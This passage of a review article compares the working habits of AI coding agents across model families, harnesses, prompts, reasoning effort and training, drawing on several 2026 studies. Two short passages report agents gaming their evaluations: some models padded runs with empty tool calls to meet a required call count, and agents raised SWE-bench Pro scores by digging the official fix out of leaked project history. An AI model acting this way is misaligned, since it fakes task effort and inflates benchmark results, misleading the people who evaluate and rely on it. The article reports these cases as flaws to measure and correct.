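The similarity score is 1 when the numbers in two profiles have the same proportions. For each configuration, the researchers took its profile from one group of projects and looked for the most similar profile in the other group. The closest match belonged to the same configuration 85.1% of the time, compared with 0.9% by chance. The rate was 85.5% among the 107 configurations that shared a harness, so the matches didn't depend only on differences between harnesses.

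One problem with this result, which the paper acknowledges, is that the configurations did not all attempt the same mix of tasks. The Python data contain about 1,210 runs per configuration, enough for five attempts at roughly 240 of the 860 tasks. If a model was given mostly easy bugs in both groups of projects, its profiles could match for that reason alone.

Their test across programming languages is more convincing because it avoids this problem. Sixteen agent configurations each attempted the same 111 tasks five times, in Go, Java, Python, Rust and TypeScript. The researchers subtracted each task's average from each agent's numbers, then used profiles built from three of the languages to identify the agents in the other two, and vice versa. They picked the right configuration 90.3% of the time, compared with 6.25% by chance. With the worst choice of languages, they were still right 56.3%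 of the time.

The mix of action types alone identified the right agent 87.5% of the time, while the variety of actions and the rate of switching between them did so only 36.3% of the time. Badertdinov and Golubev therefore describe the profiles as signatures of low-level operation, not of problem-solving strategy. The method can identify an agent without showing how it decided to divide the work.

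### Distance to a correct solution

*Dissecting Model Behavior Through Agent Trajectories* (Gupta, Chaturvedi and colleagues, 2026) measured agents' progress, which action counts don't show, by comparing the code after each edit with known correct fixes. The researchers, at Amazon Web Services, ran 38 models from seven families in the same harness, for a total of about 154,000 runs.

Their measure treats a fix as a set of added and deleted lines. If d(t) is the set of lines that the agent has changed by time t, and P is the set of changes in a correct fix, the distance is

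D(t) = min_P (1 − |d(t) ∩ P| / |P|)

The fraction is the share of a correct fix that the agent has already made. The minimum selects whichever correct fix is closest at that moment. Distance starts at 1 and reaches 0 when the agent has made every change in one of the fixes.

In one run, Claude Opus 4.6 repaired a bug in Django in three edits. The first edit made two of the six changes in one known fix, so the distance fell from 1 to 0.67. After the second edit, the code was closer to a different known fix. The agent had made four of that fix's eight changes, so the distance was 0.5. The third edit completed that fix and brought the distance to 0.

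A bug may have many correct fixes, and nobody can list them all, so Gupta and colleagues used the ones their agents had found. In the main experiment, agents attempted each task 105 times. On the SWE-bench Verified tasks solved at least once, an average of about 82 attempts succeeded. When every attempt at a task failed, they used the project's official fix. They also measured each successful run against its own final patch, because otherwise an unusual but correct solution would never reach 0.

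The measure compares text, so a correct line with a different variable name counts as missing. Extra lines, such as comments or unrelated cleanup, don't increase the distance.

Backtracking is the distance that an agent has lost since its best point so far:

B(t) = D(t) − min_{s≤t} D(s)

A run by Gemini 3.1 Pro on Astropy, a Python library for astronomy, shows how this works:

| State of the code | Distance | Best so far | Backtracking |
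|---|---|---|---|
| Before any edit | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Agent corrects the faulty line | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Agent undoes the correction | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Agent fixes a second bug | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Agent restores the correction | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The agent undid a correct fix to compare the program's behavior with and without it, and found another bug in the same file that the official fix doesn't address. Backtracking was useful here, although it delayed the solution. In another case, Gemini 3 Flash wrote a correct fix early in the run, replaced it with a more complicated one, and failed. A high backtracking score can therefore come from careful experiments or from losing a good solution.

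Gupta and colleagues also calculated the share of distance-changing edits that moved the code away from a solution. In the Gemini 3.1 Pro run, this was one edit in four, or 25%.

### Equal scores, different paths

Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro both solved 80.8% of SWE-bench Verified. Gupta and colleagues found several differences in how they got there:

| | Opus 4.6 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|
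| Edits that moved away from a solution | 9.4% | 14.2% |
| Highest average backtracking during a run | 0.014 | 0.047 |
| Runs that wrote the fix in one edit | 70% | 77% |
| Spread in when runs got halfway to a solution | 0.15 | 0.36 |

The last row shows the range covered by the middle half of the runs, as a share of run length. The researchers emphasize that Gemini's backtracking was three times as high, based on the second row, but it was only about one and a half times as high in the first row. Both models wrote the fix in a single edit in most runs, so the large differences in the averages come from a minority of runs and from timing.

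Opus and Gemini also tested on different schedules. Opus started writing its own small tests early, made most of its edits around the middle of the run, and relied mainly on the project's existing tests toward the end. Gemini used its own tests at a steady rate for almost the whole run and turned to the project's tests only near the end.

GPT-5.6 Sol and Grok 4.7 are a closer match in how often they backtrack, but they make progress at different points in a run. On Deep-SWE, a benchmark with larger repairs, Sol solved 72.6% of attempts and Grok solved 72.4%, and only about 1% of their edits moved away from a solution. Sol typically got halfway to a solution 41% of the way through a run. Grok made almost no progress until 60% of the way through and typically got halfway at 69%. An operator who checked both agents midway through a run would usually find a partial fix from Sol and almost nothing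 from Grok, though both were about equally likely to succeed.

Whether two models look different also depends on the measure. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol had the same score on Deep-SWE and nearly the same average distance over the run (0.47 and 0.46). But average distance treats every run as having the same length, so it doesn't show when one agent takes several times as many actions as the other, as Opus did on the tasks that Badertdinov and Golubev examined.

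### Different prompts and a Claude judge

The paths that Gupta and colleagues describe depend on both the model and the harness, which they adapted to each family to get the best results from each model. To encourage Claude models to use tools, they set a target, such as "make 50+ tool calls." Gemini and Grok often responded to the same instruction by making empty tool calls until they reached the number, so the researchers told them to use tools as much as possible instead. GPT models had their own tool for changing files, and Grok had separate tools for viewing and editing.

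Differences in prompts affect the comparison on SWE-bench Verified, where Opus 4.6 had a prompt written for Claude models and Gemini 3.1 Pro had a general one. A target of 50 tool calls gives an agent a reason to keep testing after it has fixed the bug, which might explain some of Opus's late tests.

The comparison on SWE-bench Pro is better controlled because the configuration files list the same general prompt for both models. Their testing schedules still differed, and Gemini backtracked more, although both rates were low (1.7% and 0.4%). Some of the difference therefore remains without the Claude prompt. Different settings could also explain the differences between Sol and Grok. Sol ran at maximum reasoning effort with instructions specific to GPT models, while Grok ran at its default settings.

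The general prompt also includes a version of the standard plan that Liu and colleagues studied. The models carry out this plan differently, but the results don't show how they would have divided the work without it.

Claude Opus 4.6 labeled the actions in these runs, including its own. Its labels determine how much testing each model appears to do and when each phase of the work begins. Even impartial labeling can distort the comparison, because Claude models usually write a test script in one step and run it in the next, whereas GPT and Gemini models often do both in one command. Opus labels the combined action as running a test, so the GPT and Gemini models appear to write almost no test scripts.

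The researchers calculated the distance and backtracking figures by replaying the edits, so these figures don't rely on the judge. They also compared the backtracking results with a count of commands that explicitly undo a change. The count was equal to 14.0% of the number of edits for Gemini 3.1 Pro, 8.7% for Opus 4.6 and close to zero for the GPT models, which agrees well with the replay.

### Families or single versions

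Comparing Opus 4.6 with Gemini 3.1 Pro can't show whether a difference belongs to Claude and Gemini or only to those two releases. For a habit to belong to a family, successive versions should share it and other families should not. Badertdinov and Golubev ran several versions of Claude Opus and GPT on the same 110 tasks in the same harness:

| | Opus 4.6 | Opus 4.7 | Opus 4.8 | Opus 5 | GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
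|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actions per run | 47.2 | 42.8 | 33.2 | 47.6 | 24.4 | 24.2 | 12.8 |
| Edits made with a Python script | 0.3% | 4.6% | 4.3% | 7.7% | 55.1% | 69.0% | 72.1% |
| Actions spent reviewing own changes | 4.4% | 3.1% | 3.9% | 4.6% | 6.9% | 8.5% | 11.4% |
| Reads that use a command for selected lines | 6.9% | 58.8% | 61.0% | 57.7% | 53.6% | 87.4% | 76.4% |
| Test runs set to short output | 22.7% | 71.7% | 96.2% | 99.8% | 97.6% | 100.0% | 99.4% |

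Editing with Python scripts is the behavior most likely to be characteristic of a model family. Every GPT version used scripts for most of its edits, while no Opus version used them for more than 8%. All the GPT versions also spent a larger share of their actions reviewing their changes than the Opus versions did.

Opus 4.6 rarely read only selected lines, while Opus 4.7 did so for most reads. By Opus 5, Claude's use of shortened test output matched GPT's. On these two habits, Opus 4.7 was closer to GPT-5.4 than to Opus 4.6.

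The difference in the number of actions between the families in the table depends on the reasoning effort settings. The Opus models ran at high effort and the GPT models at medium. At its highest effort, GPT-5.5 took more actions than Opus 4.7 or 4.8. A tester should also look at every version in a family. Opus 4.6 and Opus 5 took almost the same number of actions, so comparing only those two would miss the large fall and rise between them.

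Backtracking separates the GPT-5 models from every other family on SWE-bench Verified, but the pattern is weaker on harder tasks. This table gives the range for each family in the results of Gupta and colleagues, leaving out OpenAI's open-weight models:

| Share of edits that moved away from a solution | SWE-bench Verified | SWE-bench Pro | Deep-SWE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | 4.2–9.9% | 0.4–1.1% | 1.1–2.0% |
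| GPT | 0.9–1.6% | 0.3–1.6% | 0.2–1.4% |
| Gemini | 14.2–16.9% | 1.7–2.7% | 0.6% |
| Grok | 9.6% | 5.9% | 1.2% |
| Qwen | 4.2–6.5% | 0.7–2.7% | 1.3% |

The backtracking figures don't support Gupta and colleagues' description of the signatures as stable across benchmarks. Gemini 3.1 Pro went from 14.2% on SWE-bench Verified to 1.7% on SWE-bench Pro, and the Claude and GPT ranges overlap on both harder benchmarks. Deep-SWE mostly involved newer models, but Opus 4.8 ran on all three benchmarks, with backtracking rates of 9.3%, 0.8% and 1.2%. The researchers attribute the lower rates to larger repairs, which involve many edits across several files, so a single edit is less likely to undo much of the work. If so, the measure depends as much on the size of the repair as on the model.

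On SWE-bench Verified, Opus 5 got close to a solution earlier in successful runs than Opus 4.6 did, though the two models backtracked at similar rates (9.0% and 9.4%). Opus 5 typically came within 0.1 of a solution 37% of the way through a successful run, compared with 79% for Opus 4.6.

Some similarities between models reflect ability more than family. *Same Signal, Different Semantics* (2026) sorted 126 coding configurations into five types of trajectory. One type had a simple structure and a median of 10 turns, while another had a median of 44 turns and exploration throughout. In the same harness, mini-swe-agent, weak models tended to produce short, simple runs and strong models longer, more deliberate ones. Two strong models from different developers may therefore have more in common than one developer's largest and smallest models. Supporting a claim about a family requires testing several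 of its models, preferably of different sizes and from different releases.

### Whether a habit affects success

*Beyond Resolution Rates* (Mehtiyev and Assunção, 2026) examines whether differences in planning affect results. It covers 9,374 runs by 19 agents on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified. The agents combined 14 models with eight harnesses.

Mehtiyev and Assunção began with run length, because earlier studies had found that failed runs were longer. For all 19 agents, failed runs were 14% to 112% longer than successful ones. But when they compared different agents on the same task, the result reversed. Successful runs averaged 44.0 steps and failed runs 39.6, and the successful runs were longer on 63% of the tasks that only some agents solved.

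Both findings can be true because hard tasks take longer. Suppose a thorough agent and a quick agent each attempt three bugs:

| | Easy bug | Medium bug | Hard bug |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thorough agent | 30 steps, solved | 45 steps, solved | 60 steps, failed |
| Quick agent | 25 steps, solved | 40 steps, failed | 55 steps, failed |

Each agent's failed runs were longer than its successful ones. But on the medium bug, where the outcomes differed, the agent that took more steps succeeded. An operator can therefore infer little from a long run without also knowing how hard the task was.

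The order of the work was more closely related to success. Agents that waited longer before their first edit solved more tasks (rank correlation 0.68, on a scale from −1 to 1), and agents that spent more of their first ten steps editing solved fewer (−0.78). Agents that spent a larger share of their steps on testing also solved more tasks, but the correlation was weaker (0.50).

In one example, Claude 4 Sonnet and GPT-4 worked on the same one-line fix in the same harness and took 37 and 36 steps, respectively. Claude read the code, reproduced the bug, made one edit and tested it several times. GPT-4 failed. It found the right file but edited it repeatedly, produced 28 syntax errors and never ran the project's tests.

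Claude 4 Sonnet is also a much newer and more capable model than GPT-4. This is the main weakness of the correlations, because better models may solve more bugs for reasons unrelated to when they start editing. The sample is also small. With 19 independent agents, a correlation of 0.50 would have a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.06 to 0.78, and these agents aren't independent because several share a model or a harness. Each agent attempted each task only once, so the data can't show how much its habits vary between runs.

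One exception shows that testing isn't always necessary. An agent based on ByteDance's Doubao model spent 0.1% of its steps on testing and solved 78.5% of the tasks. The best agent, based on Claude Opus 4.5, spent 39.3% of its steps on testing and solved 79.2%. Liu and colleagues' experiment is better evidence that the order of work can affect success, because they changed the plan while keeping the model and harness the same.

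Mehtiyev and Assunção also conclude that agents apply a fixed strategy whatever the task requires. In six agents they examined, the timing of the first edit barely changed with the size of the correct fix. Claude 3 Opus edited immediately on small and large fixes alike, while Claude 4 Sonnet in one harness waited until about step 9.5. This supports the idea of a stable signature, but the size of the fix is a poor guide to difficulty, since twelve tasks that no agent solved needed ten or fewer changed lines. All 19 agents took more steps on tasks that fewer agents could solve, so they adapted in at least that respect. GPT-5 mini also adapted in experiments by Liu and colleagues, where it skipped steps on easy bugs.

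Gupta and colleagues found that Opus 5 had the highest success rate on SWE-bench Verified and also came close to a solution earliest. The results on timing here can be consistent with that finding because one study counts steps before the first edit and the other measures position as a share of the whole run. An agent that reads for ten steps, fixes the bug by step 20 and spends 30 more steps checking would be late by the first measure and early by the second.

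Gupta and colleagues found no clear link between backtracking and success. GPT-5.4 solved 80.2% of SWE-bench Verified tasks and Gemini 3.1 Pro solved about as many, though their backtracking rates were 1.3% and 14.2%.

They also found that an agent could raise its score on SWE-bench Pro by looking through a project's history for the official fix, because the public version accidentally included later versions of the code. When the researchers removed those versions, Opus 4.6 fell from 57.5% to 50.6%, while Gemini 3.1 Pro went from 54.0% to 54.5%, which put Gemini ahead of Opus. Matching agents by score can therefore produce the wrong pairs if one agent has a habit that raises its score only because of a flaw in the benchmark.

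### Outside coding

Far fewer large studies compare model families on tasks other than coding, and habits such as testing early or editing late may not have an equivalent in booking travel or writing a report.

*AgentHabit* (2026) compared 14 models on everyday tasks, using scales such as how often the agent searches the web: never, one to three times, four to eight times, or more. The 14 models form 91 pairs. The study tested whether models from the same family were more alike than the average pair:

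| Family | Similarity compared with the average pair | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 | +0.135 | 0.124 to 0.139 |
| Gemma | +0.115 | 0.094 to 0.124 |
| Qwen | +0.109 | 0.097 to 0.116 |
| Claude | −0.034 | −0.052 to −0.011 |

The three Claude models were slightly less alike than models picked without regard to family. In the other three families, models from the same developer behaved more alike. But each family has only three models, and so only three pairs, and the intervals account for the choice of tasks but not the choice of models. The GPT models are also all GPT-5.6 models, so their high score may reflect a single generation more than a habit that OpenAI's models share over time.

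*Agent Behavior Maps* (2026) looked for models that behave alike regardless of who made them. It placed 100 models on a map without running them as agents, then checked whether models close together on the map also behaved similarly on the same tasks, including the household chores in ALFWorld. They did, even when the comparison included only neighbors from other families. Having the same developer therefore does not fully explain similar behavior on these tasks. Showing that a habit is specific to one family requires comparing that family with the most similar models from other families, not only with the average.

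## Separating the effects of training, harness, prompt and reasoning effort

When two agents plan differently on the same tasks, the cause may be the models' training, the harness, the prompt or the reasoning effort. A tester can attribute the difference to one of these only by changing it and keeping the others the same.

Suppose one agent runs model A in harness X and takes an average of 40 actions to fix the calendar bug, while another runs model B in harness Y and takes 15. The gap of 25 actions could come from the model, the harness or both. To find out, the tester has to run the two missing combinations:

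| Average actions | Harness X | Harness Y |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | 40 | 30 |
| Model B | 25 | 15 |

With these results, switching from model A to model B saves 15 actions in either harness, and switching from X to Y saves 10 with either model. If model B had instead taken 38 actions in harness X, switching to Y would have saved 10 actions with model A but 23 with model B. The effect of the harness would then depend on the model, which statisticians call an interaction.

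Each possible cause needs its own comparison:

| Possible cause | What the tester changes | What stays the same |
|---|---|---|
| Harness | The software around the model | Model version, effort, temperature, wording of the task |
| Reasoning effort | The effort setting | Model version, harness, prompt |
| Prompt | The instructions | Model version, harness, tools, effort |
| Training | The training method or data | Starting model, harness, prompt, settings |

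The tasks must also stay the same, and the difference must exceed the variation between repeated runs of one configuration. Training is the hardest cause to test because the test requires the same model before and after a particular training stage. Researchers can make such pairs from open models, but the companies behind Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok don't publish them for their current models.

### The same model in another harness

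Many comparisons of agents change the model and the harness together. Rombaut cites an earlier study that compared Claude 3.5 Sonnet in the OpenHands harness with DeepSeek-V3 in Prometheus. If the Prometheus agent reproduced bugs more often, the cause could be a tendency of DeepSeek-V3 or Prometheus's rules for moving a model between stages. Rombaut makes a similar point about the finding that shorter runs succeed more often. A harness might end runs early, offer a better way of searching or allow fewer steps, and a list of actions doesn't show which.

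Badertdinov and Golubev ran each model in two harnesses. Opus 4.7 ran in a generic command-line harness and in Anthropic's Claude Code, and GPT-5.5 ran in the same generic harness and in OpenAI's Codex. In the table, a native tool is one the harness provides for editing or reading files, and redirection is a command that writes text straight into a file.

| | Opus 4.7, generic harness | Opus 4.7, Claude Code | GPT-5.5, generic harness | GPT-5.5, Codex |
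|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edits with native tool | 37.0% | 92.4% | 0.5% | 30.9% |
| Edits by redirection | 24.4% | 5.4% | 14.9% | 7.1% |
| Edits with a Python script | 4.6% | 0.2% | 69.0% | 54.6% |
| Reads with native tool | 5.5% | 90.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

In Claude Code, Opus largely stopped using its other editing methods. GPT-5.5 used the native tool in Codex for almost a third of its edits, but it still made more than half of them with Python scripts. Every GPT version that Badertdinov and Golubev tested had this habit in the generic harness. Since the habit persisted in Codex, it probably comes from the models.

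The comparison has two gaps. Without runs of Opus in Codex or GPT-5.5 in Claude Code, it remains possible that the editing tool in Codex is just less convenient than the one in Claude Code. Badertdinov and Golubev also don't give the effort level for these runs in Claude Code and Codex. They do give it for Opus 4.8, which ran at high effort in both harnesses on the same 110 tasks:

| Opus 4.8 at high effort | Generic harness | Claude Code |
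|---|---|---|
| Actions per run | 33.2 | 39.8 |
| Actions spent reading files | 25.8% | 23.9% |
| Actions spent changing files | 16.1% | 17.1% |
| Actions spent reviewing own changes | 3.9% | 1.3% |
| Reads that use a command for selected lines | 61.0% | 2.8% |
| Test runs set to short output | 96.2% | 97.7% |

Opus took 20% more actions in Claude Code than in the generic harness, but it divided them between reading and editing in nearly the same proportions. It also still shortened test output. It almost stopped using the command for reading selected lines, presumably because Claude Code has its own reading tool. Using that command had looked like a new Claude habit when Opus 4.7 appeared. Reviews of its own changes fell to a third of their share in the generic harness. Comparing Opus in Claude Code with a GPT model in the generic harness would therefore exaggerate how much less Claude reviews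 its work.

Even this comparison can't show which part of the harness matters, because Claude Code differs from the generic harness in its tools, its prompts and probably much else. Rombaut left Claude Code out of his study because Anthropic had not published its source code. To separate the effects of a harness's parts, he suggests experiments that keep the model and tools but change the loop, or keep the loop but change the rule for shortening the record.

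### The same agent with more reasoning effort

Badertdinov and Golubev also ran Opus 4.8 in Claude Code twice per task at each of four effort settings. The table omits the high setting, at which the agent averaged 39.8 actions.

| Average per run | Low | Medium | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| All actions | 31.3 | 35.5 | 54.4 |
| Exploring and reading | 14.4 | 17.8 | 27.1 |
| Changes to files | 5.4 | 6.1 | 8.3 |
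| Test runs | 4.7 | 4.5 | 5.4 |
| Actions after the last productive one | 6.1 | 4.3 | 5.6 |
| Runs that inspect the changes after the last edit | 12.7% | 24.1% | 66.8% |

Exploring and reading account for 55% of the actions added at higher reasoning effort. Opus may not have tested any more, since the increase of 0.7 test runs has a 95% interval from −1.8 to 2.3. But it was much more likely to look over its finished changes, doing so in about one run in eight at low effort and two in three at the highest. An operator can therefore use the effort setting to change how Opus decides its work is complete, without changing the model.

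The mix of actions changed much less than the number. Exploring and reading made up 46% of actions at low effort and 50% at the highest, and the agent switched between types of action at nearly the same rate. The mix is therefore a better guide than the number of actions to a model's own habits.

A difference in reasoning effort can easily be mistaken for a difference between model families. In the generic harness, GPT-5.5 took 24.2 actions at medium effort and 43.4 at the highest, an increase of 19.2. That is about the same as the gap of 18.6 between GPT-5.5 at medium effort and Opus 4.7 at high effort. GPT-5.5 still made about 70% of its edits with Python scripts, and its share of reviews hardly changed (8.5% and 8.7%), so neither habit depends on effort.

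Keeping reasoning effort the same is straightforward for one model but not for models from different companies, because each developer defines its own settings. "High" need not mean the same amount of thinking at Anthropic as at OpenAI. It is fairer to run each model at all its settings and compare the whole range. If one family takes more actions at every setting, the choice of setting doesn't explain the difference. Testers can also match models by how much text they produce or what a run costs.

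### Changing only the prompt

*Projecting the Emerging Mindset of SWE Agent* (Zhuo and Liu, 2026) changed only the instructions. The agent could read code but not modify it. It explored a software project, took notes, and stopped when it decided it understood enough. The tasks were to describe the project's architecture, work out the requirements behind it, trace how the code implements a feature, and review the code for risks.

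The agent ran under four versions of the prompt:

- The natural version added no special instructions.
- The suppression version told the agent to treat anything it already knew about the project as a weak hint and to rely on the code.
- The pressure version gave it a budget of 12 turns and reminded it to wrap up.
- The combined version included both instructions.

Four models worked on four tasks in each of six projects under all four prompts, for a total of 384 runs.

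Suppression barely changed what the agents did compared with the natural prompt. Their runs were about as long, and they covered about as many files and moved between tools in the same way. Pressure shortened the runs of all four models, and most of the models also wrote more reasoning before each action. GPT-4.1's time per turn rose from about 5 seconds to over 15, although Zhuo and Liu caution that slow servers could explain some of the increase.

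Pressure also changed the way each model explored, but not in the same direction:

| Model | Natural prompt | Change under pressure |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Mostly close reading of neighboring code | Less close reading, more note-taking and more moves from an overview into detail |
| GPT-4.1 | An even mix | More time on notes and conclusions, less close reading |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | Mostly moves from navigation into reading | A more even mix |
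| Qwen3.5 | More skimming than any other model | Less skimming, more moves from an overview into detail |

As in the invented example, the prompt and the model interact. The same sentence in a prompt has different effects on different models, so a tester can't measure its effect on one model and subtract it from another's results.

Language models then graded the agents' conclusions. Scores for relevance to the task ranged from 0.174 for GPT-4o to 0.868 for Qwen, but only from 0.608 to 0.632 across the four prompts. Under pressure, the agents mainly got worse at deciding when to stop, and their average grade for this fell from 0.715 to 0.633.

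Each combination of model, project, task and prompt ran only once, which is the experiment's main weakness. Large effects, such as the shorter runs under pressure, are still clear because the average for each model and prompt covers 24 runs. The finding that suppression changed nothing is less certain, since ordinary variation between runs could hide a small effect. All four models are also older than the GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5 generation.

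Zhuo and Liu made 24 more runs with GPT-4.1 in which instructions arrived during the work. A panel of language models judged the run so far, and a coach could add a hint or reject the agent's conclusion. The agent took 2.5 times as many turns and opened 3.4 times as many files, but the code supported its conclusions less well than in the earlier runs. Until the point where a run without coaching would have ended, the agent explored much as usual. After that, it mostly kept trying to conclude, so the extra instructions prolonged the work without improving the plan.

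A prompt can also change an agent's steps with little effect on the result. Rombaut cites a 2026 study by Chen and colleagues in which instructions to write more or fewer tests changed the share of solved tasks by at most 2.6 percentage points in a minimal harness. But Liu and colleagues saw success rates fall when they deleted the plan from the prompt. Testers therefore need to look at the trajectories when they compare prompts, and check whether each family had the same prompt. Gupta and colleagues used a separate prompt for each family, which makes it hard to compare the families in their experiments.

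### Fingerprints and inherited habits

Commercial developers don't release their models at successive stages of training, so researchers look for indirect signs of training's effects in the agents' trajectories. Oderinwale compared ten coding agents, seven of which used the same harness, SWE-agent. The aim was to find each agent's fingerprint, a pattern in its actions that distinguishes it from the others.

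The first step was to build a vocabulary of actions. Oderinwale borrowed a method that developers use to divide text into tokens. It starts with single actions and looks for the pair that most often occurs together. Suppose that pair is "edit, test." The method makes it a new unit and replaces it wherever it occurs, so that

search, read, edit, test, edit, test

becomes

search, read, edit-test, edit-test.

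It then looks for the next most common pair, which may include units it has already built. Oderinwale stopped at 192 units. With this vocabulary, a program trained on the fingerprints identified the right agent for 85.7% of new runs, compared with 11.1% by chance. A chance level of 11.1% corresponds to nine agents, so the test probably left one out.

The result is weaker as evidence about models. Three of the ten agents had their own harness, and the program almost perfectly identified the agents whose steps were largely fixed, such as Agentless, which always takes 13 steps. Oderinwale also chose the vocabulary size partly by how well it separated the agents, which may have raised the accuracy a little. Agents that shared a harness provide better evidence about the models. Among these, the program often confused GPT-4 with Claude 3 Opus, which come from different developers but are two of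 the oldest models in the set.

To measure how far apart two agents are, Oderinwale applied the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which Rabanser and colleagues used to compare runs, to the share of each unit in the agents' work. On its scale from 0 (the same shares) to 1 (no units in common), the results were:

| Comparison | Divergence |
|---|---|
| A teacher model and the student trained on its runs | 0.250 |
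| Models of one family from different generations | 0.518 |
| The same model in two harnesses | 0.533 |

The student model, SWE-agent-LM-32B, is a version of Alibaba's Qwen2.5-32B trained on recorded runs of its teacher, Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The student was closer to its teacher than Claude models of different generations were to one another. Both had the same most distinctive pair of actions, creating a file and then running a test.

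The shared harness can't explain this similarity, because the other Claude models in the family comparison ran in SWE-agent too. But the study lacks the most useful control, the original Qwen2.5-32B in the same harness, so it doesn't show how close the student was to Claude before training. Copying the teacher more closely was also only weakly related to success. The student shared 20.4% of the teacher's tool patterns in runs that passed and 19.3% in runs that failed.

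Oderinwale concludes that agents behave most alike when one has learned from the other or when their models come from the same period. Models from the same period may be similar because developers adopt similar training methods at about the same time. Another possible explanation is that weak agents get stuck in similar ways. Claude 3 Opus solved 11.7% of the tasks and GPT-4 solved 18.0%.

The figure for two harnesses comes from an extreme case. Claude 3.5 is the only model in the set with two harnesses: SWE-agent, which lets it choose its own steps, and Agentless, which doesn't. This comparison shows that a harness can change an agent's behavior as much as a new model generation does, but two ordinary harnesses would probably produce more similar behavior.

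### Rewarding an agent for being consistent

Training experiments on open models can provide a control that comparisons of finished models lack. Abichandani and colleagues built on their earlier measure of disagreement between repeated runs. They first trained a small network to predict, from the record of a run so far, how much two continuations would disagree. They then trained Qwen2.5 models by reinforcement learning, giving higher rewards for lower predicted disagreement.

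For comparison, they gave the same starting models supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to reproduce worked examples, in this case successful runs by experts. They tested every version eight times on each of eight tasks per benchmark, at temperature zero. ToolSandbox contains everyday jobs such as managing a calendar, and τ²-bench simulates an airline's customer service. The table shows how much repeated runs disagreed for the model with seven billion parameters:

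| | ToolSandbox | τ²-bench |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.672 | 0.873 |
| After supervised fine-tuning | 0.664 | 0.800 |
| After the consistency reward | 0.317 | 0.875 |

The reward cut disagreement by more than half on ToolSandbox and had no effect on τ²-bench, where supervised fine-tuning helped a little. Abichandani and colleagues suggest that early differences build up in τ²-bench's long customer-service conversations. Only the training differed, so the ToolSandbox result is direct evidence that training can make the same model plan more consistently.

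The test is still small, and GPT-4.1 judged which actions were equivalent for both the reward and the evaluation, so the model may have learned GPT-4.1's standard of consistency. A person agreed with GPT-4.1 on 29 of 30 pairs of actions, which makes this less of a worry.

Training an agent to be more consistent did not make it succeed more often. On ToolSandbox, the original model completed 19 of its 64 attempts and the model trained for consistency completed 16, a difference that could easily be chance. On one τ²-bench task, the agent's average progress fell from 0.375 to 0.125 after the training, and the standard deviation fell from 0.518 to 0.354. Those figures match three successes in eight runs before the training and one in eight after, so the agent's results varied less because it failed more often.

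The coefficient of variation, which Abichandani and colleagues also used to measure consistency, is misleading in the same case. It is the standard deviation divided by the average, and it rose from 1.38 to 2.83 because the average fell faster than the standard deviation. The agent therefore looks less consistent, although its results had become more alike. A tester should always report the average next to the coefficient.

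Abichandani and colleagues prove that if the disagreement U from some point in a run is below 0.25, the agent's next action has a probability of at least 1 − 2U of falling within a single group of equivalent actions. At U = 0.1, for example, the agent has at least an 80% chance of taking its usual action or an equivalent one. The trained model's disagreement of 0.317 is still too high for this guarantee to apply.

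### Imitation, reinforcement and the variety of plans

Developers commonly give a model supervised fine-tuning first and reinforcement learning afterward. Both can reduce variety. Supervised fine-tuning raises the probability of the one action in the example, even if others would have worked, while reinforcement learning raises the probability of whatever earned a reward. Researchers often measure variety by entropy:

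H = −Σ p log₂ p

Here p is the probability of each possible action. If an agent is equally likely to take any of four actions, the entropy of its choice is 2 bits. If training raises the probability of one action to 97% and leaves 1% for each of the others, the entropy falls to 0.24 bits.

The evidence is mixed on which training method reduces the variety of a model's outputs more. On mathematics problems, *TMS* (2026) reports that supervised fine-tuning improved the first answer but sharply reduced the variety of answers, while reinforcement learning preserved much more of it. *Entropy-Preserving Reinforcement Learning* (Petrenko, Lipkin and colleagues, 2026) shows that many reinforcement learning algorithms also reduce the variety of trajectories during training, and that changes to the algorithm can prevent this. These findings are compatible, since reinforcement learning may preserve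 more variety than supervised fine-tuning but still leave less than the original model had.

Supervised fine-tuning followed by reinforcement learning may produce the least varied reasoning. *E3-TIR* (2026) compared tool-using models trained this way with models trained by reinforcement learning alone, and grouped their written reasoning by similarity. In the later stages of training, the reasoning of the models with both kinds of training fell into fewer distinct groups.

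Small choices in the first stage of training can affect the second. In *Don't Mask the Environment*, Zhang, Makhija and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3 models on 50,000 recorded command-line runs. One version learned only to reproduce the agent's actions, as is usual, while the other also learned to predict the computer's output. Both then went through the same reinforcement learning.

After the first stage, the two versions of the smaller model succeeded on 4.5% and 4.4% of first attempts on Terminal-Bench 2.0. After reinforcement learning, the usual version reached 5.6% and the predicting version 7.2%. With the larger model, the usual version did better on the first attempt (12.3% against 11.0%), but the predicting version solved more tasks when it had 16 attempts (27.0% against 23.6%).

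The predicting version kept more variety, mainly in the details of commands, such as file names and options. This kind of variation lowers argument consistency more than it lowers tool sequence similarity. Zhang and colleagues raised the temperature of the usual version until its entropy matched that of the predicting version, but this barely changed its results. So two agents with the same amount of randomness can differ in whether their variations are useful. The reported margins of error cover repeated attempts but not repeated training, so retraining could give somewhat different numbers.

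No simple rule links training methods to the length of a plan. *ASTRA* (2026) compared a model in its original form, after supervised fine-tuning and after reinforcement learning, and found no systematic change in the number of steps. However, the model wrote the most text in its original form, the least after supervised fine-tuning and an amount in between after reinforcement learning. In the experiments by Zhang and colleagues, the smaller model's runs became shorter during reinforcement learning if it had learned to predict results, while the usual version's runs grew longer toward the end. We therefore can't infer from GPT-5.6 Sol's short runs how OpenAI trained it.

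### What reinforcement learning changes in a run

*What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a trained agent makes better decisions at each step. The researchers put Qwen3-4B and a version trained with reinforcement learning into identical mid-run situations and sampled 16 next actions from each. One task was FrozenLake, a game of crossing a grid without falling into a hole, where they could calculate the exact value of every move. The other was programming, where they ran tests on the code after each step.

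| | FrozenLake | Programming |
|---|---|---|
| Situations in which the trained version chose better | 42.8% | 46.8% |
| The same, right after an error | 65.7% | 67.3% |
| Runs completed after an error, trained version | 51.3% | 38.5% |
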